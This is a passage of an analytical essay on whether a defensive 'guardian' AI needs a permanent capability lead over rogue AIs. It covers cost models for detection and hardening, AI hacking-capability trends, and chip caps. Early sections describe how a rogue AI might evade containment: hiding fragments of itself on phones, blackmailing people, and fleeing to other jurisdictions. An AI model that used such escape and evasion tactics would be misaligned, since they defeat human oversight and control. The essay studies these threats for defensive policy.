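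Vermeer also describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed. The vermin would not have to find the rogue AI, but they would have to adapt quickly enough that it could not delete them. A kill switch would let people remove the vermin after the crisis, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first.

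Gruetzemacher would send in the hunter only after people had contained the rogue AI by cutting off data centres, networks or power. The hunter would then face a weaker opponent, but the search could still be difficult because the rogue AI might have hidden pieces of itself on people's phones and computers, along with a program that monitors the news and reassembles the pieces once the restrictions end. People could leave the restrictions in place or replace the equipment, but Gruetzemacher doubts that they would accept the burden unless the damage had already been close to existential.

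*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that the people or companies that run a guardian are liable for what it does, so a guardian hunting a rogue AI would also have to obey laws that the rogue AI could ignore. The rogue AI could steal money, take over other people's servers and blackmail them into helping. It could also move to a country where the guardian had no right to act. But the guardian would have some advantages, such as legal access to money and staff, public trust and the cooperation of the authorities.

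How much the law would limit a guardian depends on who ran it. A private security company could do little outside its clients' computers. An AI police force could act only in its own country and only after a crime, so it might have no right to stop an AI that gained power through persuasion alone. An army or a secret service could act abroad, but other countries might treat this as an act of war. Governments could give defensive AI wider powers, though the article warns that such laws might be dangerous and would be hard to pass. It also notes that some owners might want their AI to take over and would resist any attempt to stop it.

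This makes it harder for a guardian to win with little or no lead in ability, but it does not show that the lead must be permanent. A law that let a guardian act sooner might help more than another year of improvement, and it would not have to be renewed whenever rivals improved.

### What would an endless race cost?

If safety depends on the guardian's lead, its makers can never stop improving it. If they were four months ahead of their nearest rival, they could pause for at most four months, even if they found a safety problem that would take longer to fix. Each new version might also behave differently from the one before, and they would have little time to check.

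Whoever ran the guardian would hold enormous power for as long as the race lasted. No other system would be strong enough to correct it, and its owners could resist any demand to give up control by saying that a rival would overtake them. LeCun worries about this even though he wants good AI to stay ahead. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he calls the concentration of power through proprietary AI "a much bigger danger than everything else". He thinks many people should have strong AI. That would spread power more widely but make it harder to keep the worst of those people behind.

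Another drawback, raised by a member of Grace's reading group, is that even a guardian with humane values would need "strong egoistic traits" to remain superior to newer AIs. It would have to secure chips and energy before its rivals did, and people fear a rogue AI partly because it might do the same.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) advise the United States to concentrate on avoiding disaster at whatever pace AI develops, rather than trying to win the race to advanced AI or slow it down. The government would make the systems around AI more resilient and prepare to counter rivals' military uses of it. This work would have to continue as those uses changed, but the country could fall behind without losing everything.

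A guardian that could cap its rivals' abilities, as Bostrom's singleton could, would not have to race them. Similarly, nuclear inspectors do not have to know more about bombs each year than the people who might build them, as long as they can keep track of the uranium and plutonium. The argument for a permanent lead assumes that rivals keep improving, so it fails if the guardian can cap them, even if a single defeat would be irreversible.

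The cap would still leave a great deal of power with whoever enforced it. But people could stop at a version of the guardian that they had tested, and they would have time to argue about who should control it. The cap would be hard to enforce. If researchers learned to get more from each chip, a fixed limit on chips would allow stronger systems every year, and the guardian would have to tighten the limit or start improving again. It would also have to find every project that tried to avoid the limit, because any project it missed would be an undetected competitor.

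## When is protective work done once, and when must it be repeated?

A guardian AI could stop improving once it had finished its protective work, so whether it needs a permanent capability lead depends largely on which kinds of work can be finished. The mathematical model in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) can support either a permanent lead or a one-time head start, depending on a few conditions. Nagaraj and Lee, who work for the US Federal Reserve, built the model to study AI-aided cyberattacks on the financial system. In it, an attacker keeps becoming more capable, and a defender decides what to spend money on.

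Nagaraj and Lee do not discuss guardian AIs, so treating their defender as a guardian and their attacker as its strongest rival is an extrapolation. They also chose their numbers only to illustrate the equations, so the model can show what the answer depends on but cannot forecast outcomes.

In the model, the defender can spend its money on detection (watching for attacks and responding to them), removal (making a dangerous option unavailable to everyone), or hardening (making attacks through the remaining options less likely to succeed). Detection limits only reversible damage. Removal and hardening reduce the risk of irreversible damage, such as a huge payment that a bank cannot call back.

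Nagaraj and Lee assume that detection never stops an irreversible action in time. That is reasonable for a payment that takes a second, but a takeover by a rogue AI might need weeks of preparation, during which a guardian could notice and step in. Detection is therefore probably more useful to a guardian than they assume, and the resources it requires matter more. The case for a permanent lead depends on detection coming in time, because otherwise a guardian that hunted rogue systems could not prevent a catastrophe however far ahead it was.

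### The cost of keeping up

Detection is a recurring defence. In the model, the amount of detection a defender needs is proportional to the attacker's capability. Let a₀ be the attacker's capability today, c the detection needed per unit of capability, and k the yearly cost per unit of detection. Detection then costs kca₀ this year, and if the attacker's capability grows at a rate g, so does the cost.

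To add up all the future bills, Nagaraj and Lee use a discount rate, r, which makes a cost count for less the further away it is. At a rate of 10%, a bill of 1 due in a year counts as about 0.9 today. The total is

C = kca₀ / (r − g)

Suppose kca₀ is 1 and r is 0.10. Detection then costs 10 in total if the attacker never improves, 20 if it improves by 5% a year, and 100 if it improves by 9% a year. As the rate of improvement g approaches 10%, the total grows without bound, because each year's discounted cost is almost as large as the previous year's.

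A defender with a budget B can therefore keep up only if the attacker's growth rate is no higher than

g* = r − kca₀ / B

The published formula has R where it should have the budget B. With a budget of 20, the defender in the example can match an attacker that improves by up to 5% a year. Nagaraj and Lee write that no finite budget is enough above that rate, but this is true only once the attacker's rate of improvement, g, reaches r. A budget of 100 would be enough against an attacker that improves by 9% a year.

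Real attackers may already have passed the point beyond which no budget is enough. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how long a hacking task AI models can complete alone, measured by the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then did much better than the trend predicted. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, the safety research firm Lyptus Research found a doubling every 5.7 months since 2024.

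A doubling every 4.7 months corresponds to a growth rate g of about 1.77 per year, far above a discount rate r of 0.10. Nagaraj and Lee assume that g is below r so that the costs stay finite, and they call g the main quantity that still needs to be measured.

Task length is not the same as attack strength, though, and an AI that can work alone for twice as long may not need twice as much detection to stop it. AISI also had only six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, and its simulated company networks had no defenders. But the model's assumption holds only if the detection needed rises very little with task length. At the 4.7-month pace, the total cost has no limit if each doubling of task length raises the detection needed by more than about 4%.

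Growth this fast can't last forever, so the total cost is finite. Even so, five years of doubling every 4.7 months would multiply capability by about 7,000. If detection had to keep pace and its unit price stayed the same, its yearly cost would rise by the same factor.

### Can defence get cheaper just as fast?

The price of detection probably would not stay the same, because defenders have AI too. Nagaraj and Lee do not model the defender's capability as something that grows, but a small extension of their formula can include it. If detection gets cheaper at a rate s, the yearly bill grows at g − s instead of g, and the total becomes

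C = kca₀ / (r + s − g)

In the example with g at 9%, a guardian whose costs fall by 4% a year pays 20 in total instead of 100. If its costs fall as fast as the threat grows, whatever that rate is, it pays 10, the same as against an attacker that never improves.

The guardian can even improve slightly more slowly than its rival. Against a threat that doubles every 4.7 months, its total cost stays finite if the price of detection halves in less than about five months. But if the guardian stopped improving, it would soon be unable to afford detection. So for detection, the formula supports the view that a guardian must keep improving about as fast as its rivals indefinitely. It does not require the guardian to be ahead of them, as long as it can afford the current year's detection costs.

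Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave large American firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in their own and open-source software. Compared with Chinese technology firms that could not use the model, these firms more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. They fixed reported flaws as quickly as before, even though there were many more. This suggests that s can be large for some kinds of work.

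But these were some of the richest software companies in the world, and Anthropic had chosen them. Pesoli (2026), in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?*, warns that AI makes flaws easier to find without automatically making it easier to check reports, write repairs and release them. Pesoli expects this imbalance to be worst in open-source projects, where a few maintainers may receive reports as fast as AI can produce them.

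Faghani (2026), in *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation*, models unrepaired flaws as a queue. When AI finds real flaws faster than an organisation can repair them, the queue grows and attackers have more flaws to exploit. Repairs must also be installed after they are written. The survey *SoK* (2026) reports that a patch for the programs on a company's computers can take more than six months to reach 90% of them.

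So s depends on the slowest step, and a guardian protecting the whole world would have to wait for the slowest owners of computers. It would fall behind if its own abilities doubled every four months while repairs still took half a year. Bono's adversarial discount would slow it further, because attackers would work out how to get past whatever it used. An AI that could repair other people's computers directly would not have to wait for the owners, but its makers would need far more trust and legal power than Glasswing's firms had.

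### Removing an option altogether

The alternative is to give the attacker nothing to use. Nagaraj and Lee's examples include withdrawing a password, deleting a destructive tool and setting a hard limit on what an AI trading system can do. A bank might let an AI system prepare payments but give it no way to send them. An attacker who took over the system could not send money through it, however clever they were.

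In the model, removing an option takes a fixed amount of resources, whatever the attacker's growth rate, and permanently reduces the danger from that option to zero. This is a pure one-time measure, the kind that people who think a head start is enough hope to find.

But Nagaraj and Lee say that removal works only for options that people can remove outright, and that each removal is permanent only for that option. Even with one way of stealing the money removed, the bank's attacker could still try to trick an employee into sending the payment.

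The choice of programming language shows how far the removal of flaws can go. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026), in *Vulnerability Abundance*, point out that some languages make whole classes of flaw impossible. Rust, for instance, prevents most of the memory errors that attackers exploit in older languages such as C. But Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* explains that Rust deals with only some classes of flaw, though very common ones, and that Firefox's developers cannot stop all other work to rewrite decades of older code. A program written in a safer language can also still carry out a command that it should have rejected.

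Removal would be harder for a guardian than for a bank. A bank owns its systems and can delete whatever it likes from them, but a guardian would have to take options away from people who wanted to keep them. It would then have to detect anyone rebuilding what it had removed, and detection requires growing resources.

The model also leaves out the value of whatever the defender gives up. A bank loses little by requiring a person to approve large payments. A world that gave up advanced AI chips would lose more each year as the uses for them multiplied. Suppose the loss is 0.1 in the first year and grows by 9% a year. At a discount rate of 10%, the total discounted loss is 10. If the loss grew by 10% a year, the total would have no limit. The protection would not wear out by itself, but people would be increasingly tempted to undo it.

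Nagaraj and Lee say that they do not cover the discovery of entirely new classes of dangerous options. Their defender can eliminate options from a known list. A guardian facing a rival smarter than the people who drew up the list could not be sure that the list was complete. A guardian smarter than those people might find more of the dangers during its head start, but it could still miss some that a later, more capable system would find.

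### Hardening that wears away

Hardening is in between. It makes attacks less likely to succeed without ruling them out, and how long it lasts depends on what the attacker learns. The danger of irreversible harm at any moment is

danger = Λ₀ a e^(−θP)

where a is the attacker's capability, P is the amount of hardening, θ is how much good each unit of hardening does, and Λ₀ sets the scale. The danger rises in proportion to the attacker's capability and falls exponentially with hardening.

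If θ is 1, the defender can offset each doubling of the attacker's capability by adding 0.69 units of hardening. To do the same with detection, the defender would have to double it each time. If the attacker's capability grows at a steady rate, the defender adds the same amount of hardening each year.

That would make hardening cheap, except that a more capable attacker also discovers new things to attack. Nagaraj and Lee write the rate at which this happens as ξ (the Greek letter xi). In each unit of time, an attacker of capability a opens enough new weak points to cancel ξa units of hardening, and the defender has to replace them. The total cost of keeping the danger constant is

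C = p [ g / (θr) + ξa₀ / (r − g) ]

where p is the price of a unit of hardening. The first term pays for keeping up with the attacker's growing skill, and the other pays for closing new openings. The formula leaves out the cost of the hardening that the defender needs at the start.

The table continues the earlier example, with p, θ and a₀ all set to 1. It assumes a removal cost of 2, as Nagaraj and Lee do in their illustration.

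| Attacker's growth rate, g | Detection | Removal | Hardening, no new openings (ξ = 0) | Hardening, some new openings (ξ = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.09 | 100 | 2 | 0.9 | 10.9 |
| 1.77 | No limit | 2 | 17.7 | No limit |

If growing capability opens no new weak points, hardening remains affordable even against an attacker whose capability doubles every 4.7 months. If it does, the cost of hardening eventually grows without bound, like the cost of detection. In this example, hardening still costs a tenth as much as detection as g approaches r, but only because ξ is small. If ξ were 1, hardening would cost at least as much as detection.

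The main question for a guardian is therefore whether its rivals' progress keeps creating new openings. Nagaraj and Lee treat ξ as something people can reduce by design. A bank can do this by separating its systems, so that an attacker who gets into one cannot reach the others. A guardian could look for similar barriers elsewhere, such as laboratories that will not make dangerous materials on an AI's instructions. This might lower ξ a great deal without bringing it to zero.

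### Containment or runaway

So far the attacker has improved at a fixed rate whatever the defender does. Nagaraj and Lee also consider a race in which each side affects the other. Hardening leaves the attacker with fewer targets, so its capability grows more slowly, while the attacker's capability wears away the hardening. Two equations describe the race:

da/dt = a (μe^(−θP) − δ)

dP/dt = b − ξa

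Here μ is how fast the attacker's capability would grow without hardening, δ is how fast it decays when the attacker does not maintain it, and b is how much hardening the defender adds per unit of time. The attacker's capability falls whenever P is large enough that μe^(−θP) < δ. Hardening accumulates whenever a < b/ξ.

In Nagaraj and Lee's example with μ = 0.5, δ = 0.1, θ = 1, b = 0.3 and ξ = 0.5, the two sides are exactly balanced when the attacker's capability is 0.60 and there are 1.61 units of hardening. This balance is unstable, and almost any disturbance leads to one of two outcomes. In the first, which Nagaraj and Lee call containment, hardening builds up, the attacker's capability decays and the danger falls towards zero. In the second, which they call runaway, hardening wears away until none is left, and the danger grows without limit as the attacker improves.

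A curve through the balance point divides the two outcomes, and solving the equations along it shows how much an early start can help. A defender with no hardening can contain an attacker whose capability is below about 0.12. If the attacker's capability has reached 1, the defender needs about 2.8 units of hardening already in place, and at a capability of 2, it needs about 6.

Suppose the attacker begins at 0.05 and the defender does nothing. The attacker passes 0.12 after about 2.2 units of time, and a defender who starts adding hardening then, at the same rate, will lose. Doubling that rate would raise the limit from 0.12 to about 0.42, so the defender could wait more than twice as long.

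In the model, a defender with 4 units of hardening can stop adding more if the attacker's capability is below about 0.30. The attacker wears some of the hardening away, but its capability decays to nothing before the hardening gets too thin. In this case, a head start is enough for permanent safety, and the guardian never has to improve again.

This result depends on capability decaying, which is doubtful for AI. A hacking tool becomes useless when people repair the flaw it relies on, but a model stored on thousands of computers does not become less intelligent because it has few targets. If capability does not decay (δ = 0), a well-prepared defender can still keep the danger falling, but only by adding hardening forever. If the defender ever stops, the attacker eventually wears away the existing hardening and the race turns to runaway.

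The equations also assume that hardening slows the attacker's progress, which is doubtful for AI too. According to Mosk, Claude Mythos Preview's skill at finding software flaws came from general improvements in reasoning about code and working independently, and Anthropic did not train it for that purpose. People would keep making those improvements for ordinary commercial reasons even if every bank were secure. If capability keeps growing regardless and ξ is above zero, it eventually passes b/ξ, and after that a defender who adds hardening at a constant rate always loses ground. Nothing the defender builds during its head start can prevent this unless it also slows the growth of AI.

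The same doubt applies to deterrence, the last part of the model. Nagaraj and Lee let the attacker choose how much to invest in its capability, weighing the cost against the harm it expects to do. Hardening makes the investment less worthwhile, so the attacker invests less. With θ at 1, each unit of hardening reduces the attacker's investment by 63% and the harm by 86%. Harm falls further because the weaker attacker also faces better defences. This may be a fair description of a criminal gang or a government deciding whether to build a dangerous AI. It is of little use for understanding a rogue AI that is improving itself for other reasons, or one that grew out of a commercial product.

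### Do attackers ever run out of openings?

If ξ is close to zero, a guardian could do much of its work in advance. The evidence comes mostly from computer security, where people have argued for decades about whether repairing flaws leaves noticeably fewer of them. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos describe the question as whether flaws are sparse or dense. Each repair makes a program safer if flaws are sparse, but if they are dense, an attacker who loses one can easily find another.

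Mozilla's engineers used an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to find 271 flaws, which they fixed in a single release of Firefox. They had found no kind of flaw that people could detect but the model could not, and had seen no flaw that an excellent human researcher could not have found. They concluded that the "defects are finite" and that defenders would soon be able to find them all.

That conclusion depends on people having designed Firefox so that other people could understand it. Mozilla itself warns that AI-written code could become too complicated for people to follow, in which case flaws might multiply faster than anyone finds them. Some of a guardian's other problems are less like Firefox, because nobody designed human biology, or the way people respond to persuasion, to be easy to check for weaknesses.

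Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos take the opposite side, proving that a program can have an unlimited number of flaws. Their program creates a new module with five flaws each time it runs. It starts with 11 flaws and has 11 + 5n after n runs. This is weak evidence about ordinary software, because very few programs write new flaws into themselves. Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos also note that attackers have exploited fewer than 6% of published flaws, so even an endless supply of flaws would not mean an endless supply of successful attacks.

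Studies of ordinary software disagree on whether people report flaws less often as the code ages. Researchers who examined the OpenBSD operating system over seven and a half years found that reports of flaws in its original code became less frequent, though half of those flaws had survived for at least 2.6 years. Another study, of two web servers, found no such decline. *SoK* concludes that the question remains open and notes that these studies were done before AI systems did much of the searching for flaws.

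In Faghani's model, new flaws come from the defender's own changes, such as new code and altered settings. If the defender stops making changes, people eventually find every remaining flaw, but continued changes keep adding new ones. A guardian could in principle prevent new flaws by freezing the systems it protects, but this would also stop those systems from improving.

In Nagaraj and Lee's model, the attacker creates new openings by becoming more capable, even when the defender changes nothing. A recent test suggests that this happens. AISI built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberate way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in every attempt, while the two newer models succeeded in every completed run by finding routes the builders had not intended to leave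 open. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

Thesis9 cautions that the testers had turned off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup mistake gave the model a head start. Still, a more capable attacker found a way through where a weaker one had failed, so ξ was above zero for that network at that level of capability.

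This need not go on forever, because the network has a limited number of routes and its owners could use the same models to find and close them before attackers do. Mosk found something like this in Project Glasswing. The share of the firms' disclosed flaws that attackers exploited within a month fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%, mainly because a smaller share were already being exploited when they were disclosed.

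But the number of flaws that attackers exploited did not change. The firms had found many more flaws that nobody was exploiting, and it is unclear how many of those flaws attackers would have found later. Independent researchers without access to the model also shifted to other companies' code. One who had worked only on the protected firms' code before the project reported 57% fewer flaws there afterwards, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Attackers might do the same, so a guardian would have to protect nearly everything at about the same time.

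If a smarter rival does keep finding new routes, no fixed set of removals or hardening will be enough, so the guardian has to keep improving or cap its rivals' abilities. A cap would reduce the growth rate in the table to zero, and the guardian could then sustain every kind of protection. Detection would still cost 1 every year and hardening 0.1, but neither cost would grow. The model leaves out the cost of enforcing the cap.

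## Which preventive measures would still hold after rivals catch up?

If a guardian AI could cap its rivals' abilities, it could sustain every other kind of protection, so much depends on how long a cap would last. The most developed proposals for a cap focus on computer chips, because training a leading AI system takes so many of them. Like any other measure, a cap becomes less effective over time. Sometimes the guardian could renew it through diligent work, such as counting new chips and inspecting new buildings, but at other times only a guardian about as capable as its rivals could renew it, and one that had stopped improving would eventually fail.

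### Limits on advanced chips

Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train. A few factories make virtually all of the most advanced chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. A guardian could therefore find most of that computing power without being smarter than the people who wanted to use it.

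The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. BIS (2026), the US export-control bureau, says its new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, aims to keep companies from getting around the restrictions through data centres in third countries. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre will use their chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to five countries from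 which buyers might pass them on, including Malaysia and Singapore.

Chinese laboratories expect the chip rule to slow them down. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot AI usually releases a major model every six months but expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign data centres. Z.AI has already missed its November target for its GLM-5.5 model, and the rule could push the release into 2027. One source partly blamed the missed target on American companies' growing success in preventing distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers.

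A company that releases a model once a year can still overtake a guardian that has stopped improving. It just takes longer.

The rule also shows how much upkeep a limit on chips needs. Chinese companies found a legal way around the earlier restrictions, and others broke the law. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. Barnett adds that governments expecting a worldwide limit might stockpile chips in advance. Better records and more inspectors would help with all of these problems, so the upkeep mostly takes diligence.

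### How fast better methods wear a limit away

Developers keep finding ways to do more with the same chips, so a limit on chips becomes looser every year even if nobody breaks it. For example, in the same week as the reports of its delay, Z.AI released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The company says a new design lets the model match others with two to three trillion.

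In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five tests of AI ability fell about 13-fold a year. If reaching a dangerous level of ability costs the leader $1 billion, and a limit holds everyone else to a thousandth of that, the cost would fall to the $1 million limit in about 2.7 years at that rate. Anyone could then reach the dangerous level without breaking the limit.

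This example needs correcting because Roodman and Bye measured the cost of running models, while most proposed limits apply to training them. Their figure is also an average. The price of a given level of ability falls about 75-fold a year at first but only 4.7-fold a year two years later, perhaps because companies can briefly charge extra for something new. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates that running costs fall by about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the task and the level of performance. Lower running costs would matter most if a rogue AI had already escaped, since it could run more copies of itself on the same stolen computers.

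Estimates for training are no more certain. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given level falls roughly 3-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds a median of about 10-fold, but individual estimates range from 2-fold to 400-fold, and the paper describes the method as quite unreliable. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* also gives a best guess of 10-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* has the highest central estimate, although its overall estimate for the next year is only about 20-fold.

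The table shows how long a limit set at a thousandth of the leader's computation would last at different rates.

| Yearly fall in the computation needed for training | Years until the limit no longer protects |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 10.0 |
| 3-fold | 6.3 |
| 10-fold | 3.0 |
| 20-fold | 2.3 |
| 60-fold | 1.7 |

A limit on the number of chips would lose its effect slightly sooner than this, because chips also improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the computation a dollar buys grows about 1.3-fold a year. If chips improved at that rate and methods improved 3-fold a year, the limit would last about 5.1 years instead of 6.3.

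Progress might slow under a strict limit, though. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that the switch to the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data could account for most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023. Both changes helped more in larger training runs. In the paper's experiments, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the older design in a small run, but 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. If this holds generally, developers who could train only small models would gain less from new methods.

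Epoch AI calculates that this account implies a fall of only 2.23-fold a year, so the limit in the example would last 8.6 years. But it warns that the paper extrapolates from its experiments to training runs about 100,000 times larger. It also notes that AI improved over the previous year without much growth in computation, probably because developers had better training data. A limit on chips would do less to slow that kind of progress.

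A cap on training would probably last longer if the guardian's makers obeyed it themselves. If they kept training larger models while they limited everyone else, they would keep discovering methods that could leak to their rivals. Rivals could also learn from the guardian's answers through distillation.

### Can the guardian keep tightening the limit?

The limit could be lowered as methods improve, but this would become more intrusive every year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a model that took 10,000 H100 chips to train in 2022. If the computation needed fell 3-fold a year, the same training would take about 1,000 chips in 2024 and about 120 in 2026. The 2026 figure is far below the roughly 760 H100s that a data centre can provide to Chinese companies without a licence under the new American rule.

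If the number of chips needed to train a given model falls 3-fold a year, a model that takes 100,000 chips today would take a single chip in about ten and a half years. At 10-fold a year, this would happen in five. Barnett thinks controlling AI through chips would probably become infeasible if one consumer GPU were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. Nobody knows whether progress will go that far, but the guardian would face serious trouble much sooner, when the necessary chips could fit in an ordinary office.

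Developers might also train one model across many small groups of chips, each below the limit. Barnett suggests that internet providers could look for the resulting data traffic, though a competent adversary might disguise it. The guardian would then need more than diligence to recognise it.

The guardian must also know how low to set the limit on chips. It can count a rival's chips without understanding AI research, but to know how many are too many, it must know what the best methods can do with them. Some rivals will keep their methods secret, so the guardian's side might need research as good as theirs to set the limit correctly. This is one reason to think that even a limit on chips requires continued improvement. The guardian could instead set a limit strict enough to leave a large safety margin from the start, but people would lose more of the benefits of AI.

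Limits on training also do little about a dangerous model that already exists. Barnett points out that a model that takes thousands of chips to train can run on a few, and that the files for the largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Nobody has found a way to prove that every copy of a model is gone. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if somebody could modify it to cause catastrophic harm, and a guardian able to police the world would almost certainly fit that definition. Its makers would have to protect its files for as long as the limit mattered, since a rival that stole them would not need to train anything.

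### Limits that countries agree on

Governments could jointly limit the size of AI training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China do this and track chips to check compliance. The coalition would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using existing AI systems.

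Banning research deals directly with the problem in the table, because a limit stays effective if methods stop improving. Barnett thinks some restrictions on research would probably be necessary if governments wanted to hold AI back for more than a few months. Inspectors could interview researchers regularly, and few people can currently advance the most capable systems, so a secret programme might have trouble recruiting them unnoticed. But tracking people would achieve much less if AI systems learned to do the research, and a guardian's makers might well use AI to do the research that produces it.

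The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* plan, presented as a recommendation and not a prediction, is less strict. In its scenario, the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040 instead of 2030. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) briefly outlines how this would work. Auditors would track 98.5% of AI chips at monitored sites, using verification technology that would take a year or two to develop. AI would improve quickly in the early 2030s. In the mid-2030s, the two countries would pause at systems as capable as human geniuses and use them to work out how to make AI safe. Later, they would deploy millions of these systems.

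If the world had 10 million advanced chips and tracked 98.5% of them, 150,000 would be untracked, and Barnett's figures suggest that this would be enough for a leading training run. A hidden project using those chips would still be at a disadvantage in the AI 2040 scenario, where the monitored companies would have far more chips and very capable AI. In a world that had dismantled its chip factories, the same chips might be enough to dominate everyone else. A permissive agreement can therefore be safer against cheating than a severe one, because it leaves the honest parties with a large lead in resources.

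The plan's duration is its weak point. Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the pause could continue indefinitely if nobody solved the safety problem. But according to the outline, the plan assumes about ten years before people can get computing power that auditors cannot track. If the safety research took thirty years, the monitoring might fail long before the pause was supposed to end. Kokotajlo doubts that researchers will solve the problem in time. So the plan is best seen as a head start that everyone must use to find something more lasting.

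Such an agreement would last only if each country trusted the monitoring. Barnett cites the US-Soviet nuclear arms treaties as a precedent, since both countries accepted intrusive inspections despite their deep distrust. But nuclear inspectors looked for missiles and bombers, which are easier to count than research projects. On the Lawfare podcast, Kokotajlo said he may regret that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until the two countries make their deal. He now thinks they would be more likely to reach one if the United States had already begun to regulate AI seriously at home.

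Some failures of an agreement would be much worse than others because they are harder to reverse. Barnett classifies a country's refusal to allow inspections as reversible, since governments can change their minds. The spread of chips into many hands would be difficult to undo. Barnett considers progress in methods almost impossible to reverse, because nobody can make the world forget a discovery. An agreement that lapsed for two years could therefore leave its members with a permanently harder task, even if they all rejoined. Barnett also warns that there may be no clear sign before the point of no return.

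### Repairing software flaws

Repairing software is attractive because it requires no control over rivals. Whether a guardian could finish the work depends on how many flaws exist compared with how many it can find. Suppose a program has 1,000 flaws, all equally easy to find, and the guardian repairs 900. If a rival later finds 50 of the original flaws, about 45 will already be fixed, leaving about five it can use. If the program began with a million flaws, the same 900 repairs would probably not affect any of the rival's 50.

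Researchers have tried to learn which situation is more realistic by measuring how often two parties find the same flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied about 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of flaws unknown to the software's makers, and estimated that outsiders discover about 5.7% of the flaws in such a collection each year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,300 reported flaws and found that 15% to 20% had at least two independent discoverers within a year. The second rate may be higher partly because people who report flaws publicly often examine the same popular programs with similar tools, while the exploits in the first study came from a private collection.

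Both figures suggest that most repairs would stop no attack in the year they were made, because nobody else would have found the flaw by then. But at 5.7% a year, outsiders would find about 44% of a collection of flaws within ten years, so a guardian that repaired them all early would prevent many later discoveries.

These studies describe people searching by hand or with older tools, and AI could change the results in either direction. A guardian that searched thoroughly enough might find nearly all the flaws that today's methods can reveal. The 1,000-flaw example would then be a good description, except that it assumes the rival can find only the kinds of flaw the guardian can. In the same program, a more capable rival might find weaknesses that the guardian could not recognise, as the newer models did in AISI's test network.

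One preventive measure is to give defenders each new model before attackers can use it, as Anthropic did in Project Glasswing. Defenders can use the head start to repair software, but attackers might have an equivalent open-weight model within months, before many companies have installed the patches. Defenders would need either a longer lead or faster installation.

Defenders would also need early access to each model that could find new kinds of software flaw, so the most capable developer would have to be willing to help them every time. If a guardian stopped improving and a hostile developer moved ahead, the hostile developer would see the new flaws first, and defenders could not patch flaws they had not discovered. Software repair therefore fits the argument for a permanent lead better than chip control does, unless flaws are few enough for one very thorough search to find them all and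 people stop adding new ones.

### Physical defences

Some defences depend less than others on outwitting an attacker. An air filter catches particles of a certain size whatever disease they carry, so a new virus would not get through just because a smarter system had designed it. An attacker would have to use another route, such as food or water. Maintaining the filters would take money and diligence, but they would work just as well if the guardian fell far behind its rivals in ability.

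But large physical defences are slow to build and hard to change. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, by researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, gives the example of the Columbia-class submarine. Construction of the first began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the submarines are supposed to serve until late this century. Even modest changes to nuclear warheads typically take a decade. Planners could accept these delays when they knew roughly how fast science would move.

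AI has already made predictions about the pace of research unreliable. From 1994 to 2016, the accuracy of predicted shapes for the most complex proteins rose from about 14% to 32%. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* calculates that, at that pace, researchers would have had to wait until the 2070s for the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold achieved within a few years. A defence that should last fifty years at the old pace of discovery might last five if rivals used AI to compress decades of research. AI might also weaken chip control. Barnett notes that factories should be easy to watch because new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature, but AI might shorten that time too.

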